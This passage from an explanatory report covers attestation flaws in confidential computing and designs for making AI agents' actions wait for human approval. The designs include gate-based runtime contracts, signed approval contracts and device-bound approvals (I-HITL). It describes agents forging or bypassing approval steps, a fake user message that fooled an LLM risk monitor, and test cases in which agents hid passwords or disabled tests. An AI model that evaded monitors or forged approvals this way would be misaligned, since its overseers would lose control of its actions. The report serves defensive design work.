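An attacker can also target the connection instead of the chips. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS, the protocol most websites use to encrypt their traffic, and lets a client check a server's software while setting up an encrypted connection. The obvious attack is a relay, in which an impostor passes the client's challenge to a genuine server, returns that server's evidence to the client, and keeps the client's data.

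Designers try to prevent relays by binding the evidence to the connection. Meta, for example, includes a hash of the connection key in its signed reports. A client should disconnect if its connection uses a different key.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of how well such binding works. The researchers tested seven cryptographic methods and none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). With each method, a client could verify a legitimate server but end up encrypting its data to a malicious one. The flaw affects Contrast, from the German firm Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The vulnerability has a high severity rating and the identifier CVE-2026-33697.

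SC Media traces the problem to the protocol's focus on software integrity rather than server location. A large service may run the same approved program on thousands of machines, all with the same measurement. A matching measurement therefore shows that some machine runs the program, but the client also needs evidence that its data is going to that machine.

The attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to redirect the client's traffic to it, but no special hardware. An IETF working group is building formal verification, or mathematical proof that a protocol has certain properties, into its standards for attested connections. The proofs will help against relay attacks only if they show that the machine which produced the evidence also holds the connection's keys.

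### Whether physical access should count

Chip makers publish a threat model for each product that states which attacks it is meant to withstand. Their responses to the recent attacks depend largely on whether the attacker needs physical access to the server.

| Attack | Missing guarantee | Physical access | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Encryption that hides repeated values | Yes | Intel and AMD: out of scope. AMD plans no fix |
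| Battering RAM | Memory addresses that lead to the right place | Yes | AMD: out of scope, no fix |
| DDRop | Current memory | Yes | Intel had already excluded devices that replay old memory |
| Fabricked | Correct routing of the security processor's traffic | No | AMD patches from November 2025 |
| Mior | Proof that writes reached real memory | No | AMD patches from August 2026 |
| Skyfall | Removal of data left in the cache | No | AMD patches from August 2026 |

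AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) responds to TEE.fail by stating that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took a similar position on earlier interposers, and added that its encryption method is not designed to resist attacks with a device that can replay old memory. DDRop is one such device.

There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks from the threat model. Few computers can withstand an attacker with unlimited time to tamper with the hardware, and data centres have guards, locks and cameras. Many customers worry mainly about attacks over the network or from other tenants on the same machine. Encryption that stops those attacks is worth having, and customers who read the threat model know what it excludes.

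Critics answer that the data centre belongs to the party customers want protection from. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and they list three ways to get the brief access that DDRop needs. A technician or contractor could install the device, someone could plant it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the operator to grant access.

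Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by an engineer who builds attestation tools, cites a rule that Scott Culp of Microsoft published in 2000, that an attacker with unrestricted physical access to a machine has in effect taken it from its owner. The essay argues that confidential computing has been marketed for a decade as if this rule did not apply. In its view, cloud TEEs can support narrow claims, such as that a certain program issued a certain certificate, but not the claim that the operator is unable to see a customer's data.

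Vendors advertise more protection than their threat models cover. Intel (2026) offers "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads" in its annual platform security report. A hospital manager who read only that would be unlikely to realize that attacks using a $159 device are out of scope.

Vendors are also less consistent than they sound about which attacks they will fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and is outside the company's threat model, but AMD patched it anyway as an extra layer of defence. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024) likewise offers an update against BadRAM, an attack in which altered memory modules mislead the processor about where data is stored. Ten months later, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD declined to fix a related attack by several of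 the same researchers.

That later attack, Battering RAM, uses a $50 interposer on the older DDR4 memory. Its inventors explain in The Hacker News (2025) that the device can be switched to malicious behavior after the server is already running. Checking the memory at start-up would not catch it. AMD's choices seem to depend on what firmware can repair as well as on the published scope.

Vendors can design hardware to resist physical attack when they sell it for that purpose. On 12 November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, and TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* describes them as protecting against sophisticated physical attacks. These chips are for embedded systems, though, so they do not help someone who rents a cloud server.

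The critics have the better argument when the operator is the suspected attacker. If a hospital trusts its cloud company and worries only about outside hackers, DDRop changes little. If it wants protection from the company itself, today's server processors do not protect it from anyone with a few minutes of physical access to the server, and a state that hosts its own data centres has as much time as it wants. This dispute does not affect Mior and Fabricked, because they need no physical access and, as the Mior team told The Hacker News, "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI", the modern form of BIOS that Mior modifies.

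### Patches and revocation

A patch protects a relying party only if the verifier requires it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the notice about Fabricked, therefore lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept for each generation of chip. For the EPYC 7003 series, also called Milan, the minimum is 29. If the verifier enforces it, a Milan server that reports version 28 visibly fails attestation, and a fallback can take over.

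An attacker with old firmware could try to lie about the version, so AMD derives each chip's signing key from the firmware version and a secret seed in the hardware. With the toy hash, a chip with seed 418 would use the hash of 418028, which is 468, as its key for version 28, and the hash of 418029, which is 042, for version 29. With a real hash function, someone who steals the version 28 key cannot work out the version 29 key, so updating the firmware makes the stolen key useless.

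Anyone who knows a chip's seed can calculate its signing key for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from a Milan processor using only software. A firmware update cannot replace the seed, which is part of the hardware, so requiring the latest version gives no protection once that chip's seed is known.

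The remaining option is revocation, in which verifiers stop accepting the chip's signatures. This works if somebody knows which chip the attacker broke, but a chip whose key was copied keeps working normally, and its owner may be the thief. If verifiers instead revoke a whole generation of processors, they cut off every honest operator who uses it along with the attacker. Reviewers would then face thousands of false alarms at once as uncompromised machines failed their checks.

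Patches also take time to arrive. AMD's first firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to supply server makers with the rest of the fix in December, a month after the attack became public. Operators must then wait for their server maker and restart their machines. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD published more than 50 notices covering over 200 vulnerabilities in the November 2026 round of security updates alone. The vulnerabilities included critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and some fixes were still pending. A verifier that insisted on the latest patches would reject many servers after such a round, but one that didn't would accept servers with known vulnerabilities.

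### Proof of location

If attested TLS is weak because its evidence does not show where the server is, one remedy is to measure how far away the server is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A machine that answers an unpredictable challenge within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back.

Checking a device's location by timing its reply works only if the reply is quick. In Jin and colleagues' prototype, producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second. Light could travel 15,000 kilometres and back in that time, which is far enough to reach almost any point on Earth. A location check would need a separate, much faster exchange, with a key that the attestation covers.

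Such a check could expose a forger who uses a stolen key on a distant machine, but not DDRop, because the interposer sits inside the genuine server at its expected location. It also would not stop every relay. The impostor could let the genuine server answer the timing challenge and still collect the client's data, unless the protocol also ties the timing to the connection, the problem the seven binding methods failed to solve.

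A simpler measure is to accept attestations only from listed machines. Apple records every server in its fleet in a ledger, and the Trail of Bits audit criticised WhatsApp's app for accepting AMD chips that did not belong to Meta. A list protects against an outsider who buys a processor in order to break it, but offers little protection against an insider who tampers with a listed machine.

### Evidence from several vendors

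Apple requires at least two independent roots of trust for components on Google's servers that could leak user data. This could expose some forged attestations. The DDRop and Mior attacks both require control of the BIOS and the hypervisor. If a separate chip from another maker measured those programs at start-up, it might record the attacker's changes even when the processor signed a report that passed verification. The attacker would then have to defeat both the chip and the processor.

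Requiring attestations from two vendors adds little protection if both share a weakness. The TEE.fail attack works on both Intel and AMD processors because they encrypt memory in a similar way, so requiring a report from each would do little to stop it. A second root of trust of a different kind would be better, and it should come from someone other than the operator. Google's Titan chip can help protect Google's customers from an intruder, but it provides only weak evidence that Google itself has not tampered with the system. A chip that records only what happens at start-up would also miss an attacker who took over the hypervisor later.

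If a machine must also pass a second, independent check that raises false alarms as often as the first, the 100 or so false alarms a day in the earlier example become about 200.

### Open hardware designs

The Mior team could only infer that AMD's security processor reads its values back. If AMD published the design, outsiders could check this directly and might find such flaws before an attacker does. Open designs for roots of trust, such as OpenTitan, already exist, but they cover a small security chip and not a whole server processor with encrypted memory.

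Publishing the design would have done little to prevent DDRop, since the lack of memory freshness was a deliberate trade-off. People can also miss mistakes in published work. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reports a flaw in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPMs. An attacker with high privileges on the machine could falsify attestation keys by timing certain operations. A buyer who has studied a published design still has to trust the factory, because checking that a finished chip matches the design is slow and expensive and may destroy the chip.

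Unmitigated Risk suggests moving the most valuable secrets from the operator's hardware to security keys, smart cards or laptops that the customer owns. The customer, rather than the operator, then has physical access to them. This suits a signing key, which fits on a coin-sized device, but a large AI model needs racks of graphics chips, which most customers will continue to rent.

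## A rule that turns failed checks into human review

A rule that sends failed checks to a person must also specify which faults the software may repair by itself, what the person's approval covers, and what happens if nobody answers. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes such a rule, called a Runtime Assurance Contract. It is a policy for software to enforce, not an agreement between two parties. Zabolotnii argues that benchmarks measure how well an agent performs and protocols list which tools it may call, but neither determines how its authority should change when new evidence arrives during a task.

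### A simple controller behind a complex one

One of the contract's closest technical precedents is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one goes wrong. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi describe it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) as a remedy for factories and defence systems whose owners kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt everything. In one anecdote, a factory never adopted a better process that its own researchers had demonstrated, because the technician who wrote the control program had left and the last attempt to change it had shut the line down.

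With Simplex, the new software can run the plant while the trusted controller stands by. The team demonstrated this by having a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and inviting the audience to put bugs into its control program. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than before.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast program that nobody has managed to verify sorts the list first. A small verified component prevents it from altering any item and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and checking that a list is in order is much easier than verifying a complicated sorting program. The Boeing 777 similarly backs up its sophisticated flight controller with a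 simpler one based on the older 747's.

The backup in Simplex is not a person, though. Sha lists human operators alongside complex software as components that nobody can verify, and gives the example of a patient who controls their own morphine pump, which has to be safe whatever the patient does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes software taking over from a pilot. In May 2016 a student in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

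So Simplex supports handing control to something simpler and more reliable, which a tired reviewer with a long queue may not be. But some of these systems do give people a role. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the backup stays in control until a set condition is met, such as a human operator having assessed the problem and handed control back. The F-16's system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot flying the aircraft. This comes close to a human fallback, and it is reasonable because the pilot is already at the controls and trained to fly.

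Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) later relaxed the requirement for a verified backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, they prove that a system can safely use an unverified backup if it checks commands as it runs. This result is more useful for a human fallback because nobody can verify a reviewer in advance, but software can recheck the conditions for an action after the reviewer approves it, as Zabolotnii's contract does.

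### The six parts of the contract

Zabolotnii's main example is an agent that prepares a medication order. The last column below fills in details that a hospital might choose.

| Part | What it specifies | Possible content for the medication agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary | Whether each action is allowed, needs review or is denied | It may draft orders, but submitting one needs review |
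| Component eligibility | Which models and tools may do which tasks | Only the model version that the hospital tested may calculate doses |
| Transition policy | What happens next, given the latest output and evidence | If the medication list is out of date, fetch it again |
| Human authority and capacity | Who may approve, with what credentials and by when, and how much work they can take on | A clinician on duty who can answer within 15 minutes |
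| Evidence schema | What the system records at every step | The versions of the list, rules and model, and the clinician's answer |
| Hard gates | Conditions that must all hold before the agent acts | The list is current, the record is complete and a clinician is available |

A component's eligibility can change during a task, so the system rechecks it before each use and after any retry, switch or policy change.

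### When the agent may act

Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or "unknown" if the system could not evaluate it. The agent may act only under this condition:

Permit = (next step is "act") AND (gate 1 = 1) AND (gate 2 = 1) AND … AND (gate n = 1)

The transition policy chooses the next step, and any single gate can veto it. An unknown result blocks the action just as a 0 does. Without that rule, an attacker who could not pass a check could break the check instead. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies checks on AI agents, also recommends refusing by default anything that cannot be checked. A careless designer might still bypass a gate by declaring that it does not apply, so Zabolotnii requires the policy to record the reason for every exemption.

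If a gate does not pass, the contract provides five ways to continue:

- **Retry:** repeat the step.
- **Switch:** use another component.
- **Escalate:** ask a person with the right authority.
- **Defer:** hold everything in a safe state.
- **Stop:** end the attempt.

In the medication example, the agent's copy of the patient's medication list is out of date, so the gate for current information fails. The system retries by fetching the list again, and that gate passes. The order still needs a qualified clinician, so the system escalates rather than acts. Zabolotnii points out that an ordinary protocol could have allowed every tool call, because each one was permissible by itself.

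If the clinician approves, the system evaluates every gate again before it submits the order. The approval covers only the versions of the patient's information, the rules, the model and the order that the clinician reviewed, so it lapses if a colleague adds a drug to the list a minute later. *Faramesh* (2026), a separate design for controlling agents, also treats a person's approval as new information for the next evaluation, not as permission in itself.

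*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to insurance. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but it no longer authorises the payment. A lapsed approval does not become valid again if the changed fact later changes back. In 42 scripted cases, the paper's controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15.

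The contract also limits repairs. Each attempt at an action has a retry budget, and every retry or switch uses part of it. When the budget is gone, the system can only escalate, defer or stop. Without this limit, an agent could repeat an unreliable check until it happened to pass.

### When nobody can answer

Zabolotnii's contract requires more than a reviewer's name in the policy, which many organisations would consider enough. One of the gates passes only if somebody with the right role has room in their queue and can answer before the deadline. If nobody can, the system defers or stops, and there is "never auto-approval". Unlike a Simplex backup, which runs all the time, a reviewer may be asleep or already have 40 cases waiting.

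The system checks a reviewer's availability when it requests the review. If a clinician approves an order and then goes home, the approval remains valid as long as nothing it covered has changed.

Deferral is safe only if the action can wait, and a patient may need a drug before anyone reviews the draft order. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking actions can delay care, deny people services and make access to scarce reviewers unequal. The contract therefore names someone responsible for the safe fallback. In this case, that person might make sure a nurse can still order the drug on paper.

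Other designers also reject approval by default, but they disagree about what an unanswered request should become:

| Design | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Runtime Assurance Contract | The action waits in a safe state or stops |
| *Right to History* (2026) | If the operator has set a time limit, reaching it counts as a rejection |
| *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) | The organisation chooses between ending the action and holding it |
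| Crewroom, Joshi's own program | The request stays open |

The last row comes from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a study of the programs that connect language models to tools. Joshi considers an automatic denial a way of answering for the person, and requires that no request be answered automatically while the program is running. The disadvantage is that the agent may wait forever. Joshi recalls that four of five other programs also wait without a time limit.

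For an action held after a failed attestation, a deadline seems better, because the evidence ages while the request waits. But the system should not record a missing response as a refusal. Zabolotnii's evidence record has separate entries for "rejected" and "timed out", so an investigator can later tell whether a person considered the request.

### Attestation as one of the gates

Zabolotnii does not include a gate for hardware attestation, but the contract has room for one. This table is an illustration of how it might work:

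| Attestation result | Gate | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh match | 1 | Evaluate the other gates |
| Stale evidence | 0 | Retry with a new nonce |
| Missing evidence or verdict | Unknown | Retry the connection |
| Inconclusive verdict | Unknown | Switch to another verifier |
| Mismatch | 0 | Switch to a server that passes |

If the repair fails or the retries run out, the system escalates to a human reviewer. If no reviewer can answer in time, it defers or stops. In the earlier example, retrying first would clear many of the false alarms caused by brief network faults before they reached a reviewer. It would rarely clear a mismatch, because a server running the wrong software will usually still be running it a second later.

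Software that connects a verifier to such a gate has to translate the verdict. A score of 1 is inconclusive on the IETF draft's scale but a pass in Zabolotnii's contract, so copying the number unchanged would turn an inconclusive check into permission to act. The organisation has to decide how to handle the draft's Warning tier, and sending those cases to review would be a natural choice.

Suppose the bank's payment agent runs on a server whose first quote is stale. The system sends a new nonce and receives a fresh quote, but the model's hash does not match the expected value. No other server is available, so the system refers the case to a human reviewer, who traces the mismatch to a legitimate update.

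The reviewer still cannot just click "approve", because the attestation gate is at 0 and the agent may act only if every gate returns 1. Zabolotnii specifies that escalation does not clear an unresolved failure. A qualified reviewer must resolve it or take over authority under a recorded policy. At the bank, the reviewer could make the payment personally. Or the bank could add the new version to its reference values and accept it as eligible for payments. A new attestation would then pass. The change would also affect every later payment, so the bank would probably want to test the update first, and it might reserve the decision for someone more senior.

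### Gates against scores

A common alternative to gates is to add up warning signs and refuse an action when the total is too high:

Allow if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … < threshold

Each *m* measures one risk, and each *w* is the weight the designer gives it. Good results on other risks can offset a serious failure on one. Zabolotnii found an example in the documentation of TypeSafe, which sells software for evaluating AI outputs. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else looks wrong, so it gets through. Another guide from the same company avoids this problem by giving each hazard its own threshold.

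Another weakness of scores from an AI model is that the text being judged can influence them. Zabolotnii cites a test by the AI evaluation organisation METR in which a language model rated the danger of an agent's tool calls, and any call rated 3 or more out of 10 waited for human review. When the testers added a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the rating was below 3 in 12 of 30 runs. The contract therefore lets a learned model's judgement reduce an agent's authority, but never grant it.

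A weighted sum can still be made to behave exactly like a set of gates. Suppose an attestation produces two warning signals, each 0 or 1. A mismatch has a weight of 0.7 and stale evidence a weight of 0.3.

| Signals | Score | Gates | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Stale only | 0.3 | Refuse | **Allow** | Refuse |
| Mismatch only | 0.7 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
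| Both | 1.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

With the threshold at 0.5, an attacker can get through by replaying an old quote from a healthy machine, because the only warning is that the quote is stale. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 means any single warning triggers a refusal, and the score then agrees with the gates in all four cases.

Zabolotnii proves in general that the two rules agree on every case if and only if the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight. In that range, any one signal is enough to reach the threshold. If the threshold is higher than some signal's weight, a case with only that signal passes the score but not the gates. The proof assumes that the weights are positive, that each signal is either on or off, that both rules read the same signals, and that each signal occurs alone in at least one case. It does not cover probabilities such as TypeSafe's.

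Once the threshold is that low, the weights no longer affect any decision, and the score works as a set of gates. *Right-to-Act* (2026) had already proved that a weighted score cannot guarantee a condition that must hold by itself, unless designers turn the score into a hard constraint. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) also works out the exact threshold at which a weighted sum preserves each gate's veto. In practice, gates are easier to get right. A designer who adds a new signal with a small weight could push a safe score past the limit without noticing, while a new gate cannot weaken the existing ones. When a gate blocks an action, the record also shows which condition failed.

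### What the tests found

Zabolotnii tested the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Of these, 87 were "injections", or planted violations, and 87 were harmless changes for comparison. The system was supposed to block 63 of the injections, which did things like write outside the permitted folders or hide a password in encoded text. It was supposed to send the other 24 to human review because they disabled or moved software tests.

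| Outcome | Gates | Score, published settings | Score, tuned in hindsight | Simple permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, should have been blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Admitted without the required review (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Harmless changes refused (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The published settings come from TypeSafe's example, where the threshold of 0.6 is far above the smallest weight, 0.25. When Zabolotnii tuned the score in hindsight, 30 of the 114 combinations of weights and threshold tested matched the gates in every case, including both mistaken refusals. The experiment therefore shows that a badly set score is dangerous, but not that gates perform better than a well-set one.

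The zeros in the table also overstate how well the gates work. In the first run, the gates admitted seven of the 24 cases that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and reran them on the same cases.

To get a fairer test, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases. Codex had access to the policy and a description of the gates, but not to their code or any earlier results. This time the gates admitted 35 of 79 injections. The tuned score admitted the same 35, and the score with published settings admitted 78.

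Nineteen of the 35 were not clear failures. Two came from a fault in the test setup, 11 used dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six weakened tests in a way that another check was supposed to catch. That leaves 16 real misses among 62 injections, or about 26%. Of those 16 injections, seven hid passwords where the detector failed to find them, eight silenced whole groups of tests, and one disguised a file path with unusual characters.

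The gates and the tuned score missed the same cases because they relied on the same detectors, and no rule for combining results can act on a violation that no detector has caught. Nor can such a rule act on a forged attestation, which the gate would record as a 1.

To test the parts of the contract that depend on memory and on people, Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events, each with an expected result. The full contract gave the expected result in all 18. A version with no memory of earlier steps got 12 right, one that accepted out-of-date checks and approvals got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the expected results, the test shows that the contract is consistent, but not how well it would work in practice.

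The last experiment had 24 invented episodes in which an agent made 72 attempts to merge code into a protected project. Two AI judges, given only the policy and the events, agreed on how the system should handle every attempt. The contract matched all 72 of their answers, but so did a separately written system with the same capabilities. None of the attempts ended in deferral, so only the hand-written sequences tested whether an action waits when no reviewer is available.

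All these cases are synthetic, and no reviewer with a real queue took part, so the results do not show how often people would answer in time or how much harm the delays would do. Zabolotnii also kept the code and test files for the original gates private, so outsiders cannot repeat the 174-case test.

### Approving a fixed contract

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, concentrate on what the reviewer approves. People who must approve a long transcript of an agent's reasoning, or a stream of unexplained tool calls, tend to tire and click "yes". He and Yu give them a fixed description of one action instead. For an agent that wants to open a firewall port during an outage, the process would be roughly this:

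1. The agent proposes the change. It has no credentials to make the change itself.
2. Software turns the proposal into an "execution contract" that states the target, the port and how to undo the change.
3. The system gathers evidence, such as network measurements and the incident report, and computes a hash of it.
4. It scores the possible consequences and decides which approvals the change needs.
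5. For a serious change, automated validators and human operators sign the contract together with the evidence hash.
6. A trusted component called the airlock checks the signatures and issues a certificate with an expiry time.
7. A broker, the only component that can change the infrastructure, checks the certificate and the current state of the network, then opens the port.

If someone changes the port number after the operators sign, the signatures no longer match. The broker refuses if the network's settings have changed too much since the approval. This resembles Zabolotnii's rule that an approval covers only certain versions, but here signatures enforce it. The evidence in step 3 could include an attestation verdict, which would tie the operators' approval to a particular state of the agent's server.

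As in Zabolotnii's contract, the airlock admits an action only if every condition holds: policy allows it, the evidence is fresh, the required reviews are complete, and the authority is still valid. But the score in step 4, which helps decide whether a person sees the action, is a weighted sum of five risks, including how many systems the action affects and how hard it is to undo. An export of patient records might score high on data sensitivity but low on everything else, and so miss human review. He and Yu reduce this danger by letting policy require stricter review for certain kinds of action, whatever their score, and by setting the weights to escalate uncertain cases. They acknowledge that the score may still underestimate a risk.

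During an incident, their design can also suspend automated approval, cancel unused certificates, and require manual approval for every new action in the affected area. He and Yu list triggers such as leaked keys and an emergency stop by an operator. A failed attestation would be a sensible trigger to add. But if the broker merely loses contact with the service that lists cancelled certificates, it refuses all high-consequence actions without human review.

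He and Yu tested a prototype with 500 contracts, each submitted five times. In 96.8% of cases, it chose the level of review that experts had assigned, and it needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a system that sends everything to a person. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4%. The tests ran on one workstation with simulated targets, so they show that the software works but not how operators would behave.

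Reviewers can be careless even when the description is clear, and He and Yu warn that people may still approve negligent changes under pressure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports some evidence in favour of human approval gates, but none that is strong. It recommends testing whether reviewers receive the evidence they need, whether a rejection blocks every route to the action, and whether a changed action needs a new approval. He and Yu's design provides for all three if the broker is the only way in. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used the operator's key, so the operator's device needs protection too.

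## Approvals that only a person's own device can give

When the bank's payment agent fails attestation, the reviewer's answer still has to reach the payment system. If it travels through the server that failed attestation, whoever controls that server can forge the answer, and the reviewer may never see the request.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) studies how to prevent this. The title stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", an approval step that an AI agent cannot take over. In the paper's experiments, agents with broad access to a person's accounts could sometimes get past ordinary approval steps. Its theory assumes a worse case, in which the agent fully controls the computer it runs on. It is sensible to assume the same of a server that has just failed attestation, since nobody knows what it is running.

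### The parties and the two properties

The model has three basic parties. The human decides whether an action should go ahead. The platform is the computer that runs the agent, and the agent controls all of it. The service carries out the action once it has proof that the human approved. At the bank, the reviewer is the human, the agent's server is the platform, and the payment system is the service. Breckenridge and colleagues add a trusted entity, which works as intended and is beyond the agent's control. It could be a phone, a hardware wallet (a small device that guards cryptocurrency keys) or even a bank branch where people meet in person.

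A protocol for these parties has two stages. During enrolment, the service stores a verification key, *vk*. Later, when the human approves a message *m*, such as "pay Northside Supplies $4,000", the service receives a proof, *π*. It accepts if

Verify(vk, m, π) = 1

A good protocol needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the human says yes to *m*, the service ends up with a proof of *m* that verifies.
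- **Approval-binding:** if a proof of *m* verifies, the human saw a request for *m* and approved it, whatever the agent did. The agent may start any number of approval sessions, and it may already be attacking during enrolment.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A payment system that rejects everything is approval-binding, and one that accepts everything is complete.

Even with both, the agent can still block or delay messages. If a reviewer approves opening a firewall port for a repair and then approves closing it, the agent could deliver only the first approval. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this problem to the service's designers, who could put both steps into one message. They also assume that the service is honest and does exactly what the human approved.

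### Why the platform can always stand in for the person

Without a trusted entity, no complete protocol is approval-binding. Breckenridge and colleagues adapt the proof from earlier work by Basin and colleagues on communication between people and servers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Because the protocol is complete, the service accepts some exchange of messages when the human says yes.
2. The human starts without any secret, and everything they see or send passes through the platform.
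3. The agent can therefore run a simulated human on the platform, show it the request and make it say yes.
4. The service receives exactly what it would have received after a real approval, so it accepts.
5. The real human has seen nothing.

Longer codes and stronger encryption don't help, and the proof holds even if the human can do cryptography in their head. The same difficulty prevents software from attesting to its own integrity.

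The proof assumes that the reviewer and the bank share no secret at the start. They could agree on a password in person, but the agent would learn it the first time the reviewer typed it, and a password does not identify which payment the reviewer meant to approve.

### What a trusted device has to add

The reviewer needs a separate device, but that is not enough. The agent must also be unable to impersonate the reviewer to the device or the device to the payment system.

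Breckenridge and colleagues express this in terms of one-way connections. A connection is confidential if the agent cannot read what passes along it, and authentic if the agent cannot alter or forge what passes along it. They prove that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The connection from device to person is confidential, or the one from person to device is authentic.
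- The connection from service to device is confidential, or the one from device to service is authentic.

A private screen is enough for the first condition. The device shows the payment with a fresh code, and the reviewer types the code into the compromised computer. The device signs the payment only if it gets back the code issued for that payment. The agent cannot approve the payment for the reviewer because it cannot see the code until the reviewer types it. The proof assumes that fresh codes are impossible to guess, but an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a three-digit code in one attempt, so a real system would need long codes or a limit on attempts.

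The code must be tied to one specific payment. Otherwise, the reviewer could approve $400 and the agent could use the code to pay $40,000. European payment law already requires the code a payer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026, *Approve What, Exactly?*).

The other way to meet the first condition is for the reviewer to answer on the device itself. A keypad that the agent cannot operate would be enough, because the reviewer can enter the payment's details on it. A button sends only a "yes", so it works only with a screen that the agent cannot fake. Otherwise the computer could show the reviewer a harmless payment while the device signed a different one.

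### Why the device must attest to its key

The second condition is that the public key enrolled with the payment system must come from the reviewer's device. In most designs, the device signs approvals with a private key, and the payment system stores the matching public key at enrolment. But the public key arrives through the platform, so the agent could create its own key pair and enrol that public key instead. The agent could then sign approvals that the payment system would accept without the reviewer's phone being involved, however secure the phone is.

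Key attestation solves this by having the phone's secure hardware sign a statement that it generated the key and will use it only under certain rules. A chain of certificates connects the statement to the manufacturer, as with a TPM's attestation key. The payment system can then refuse any key that comes without such a statement.

A bank can avoid key attestation by delivering the key itself. Some banks issue handheld readers that produce approval codes from a customer's bank card. The bank writes a secret key into the card and sends the card by a route the platform doesn't control. If the customer uses a device bought elsewhere, attestation can assure the bank that the key is held in that device.

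### When the approver would rather delegate

The discussion so far has assumed an honest reviewer. But a reviewer who gets a hundred false alarms a day might prefer to let the agent answer them, and a dishonest customer might let an agent approve a payment and then blame the agent for the loss. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of their standard. Weak I-HITL holds if the person uses the device as intended, while strong I-HITL holds even if the person tries to give the agent the power to approve requests.

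The main difference is whether the person can give the key away:

| Key | Honest approver | Approver who tries to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Not attested | Fails | Fails |
| Attested, but the owner can copy it or lend its use | Works | Fails |
| Attested, and the owner can do neither | Works | Works |

A backup phrase that restores the key on another device rules out the strong version, because the owner could give the phrase to the agent. A setting that lets the owner turn off the fingerprint check, or add a second device that the agent controls, also rules it out.

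Strong I-HITL proves that a person saw the request and acted on it, but not that they read it carefully. It also assumes that the agent cannot touch physical objects, and a determined person could build a machine to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues accept this risk because someone who built such a machine could hardly claim that the agent had acted without their knowledge.

Few existing devices meet either standard. Some of the results are:

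| Device | Version achieved | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with its own screen and keypad | Strong | It shows the action, requires a PIN and holds an attested key that cannot leave it |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Strong | The computer controls neither its screen nor its buttons |
| Bank card and handheld reader | Weak | The owner can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
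| Security key without a screen | Neither | It cannot show what it is signing |
| Push-approval app such as Duo Mobile | Neither | The service gets no evidence of where the key is |
| World app, which certifies that its user is a unique human | Neither | Approval is a tap on the screen, which software can imitate |
| Codes sent by text message or email | Neither | The code is not tied to a displayed action, and there is no attested key |

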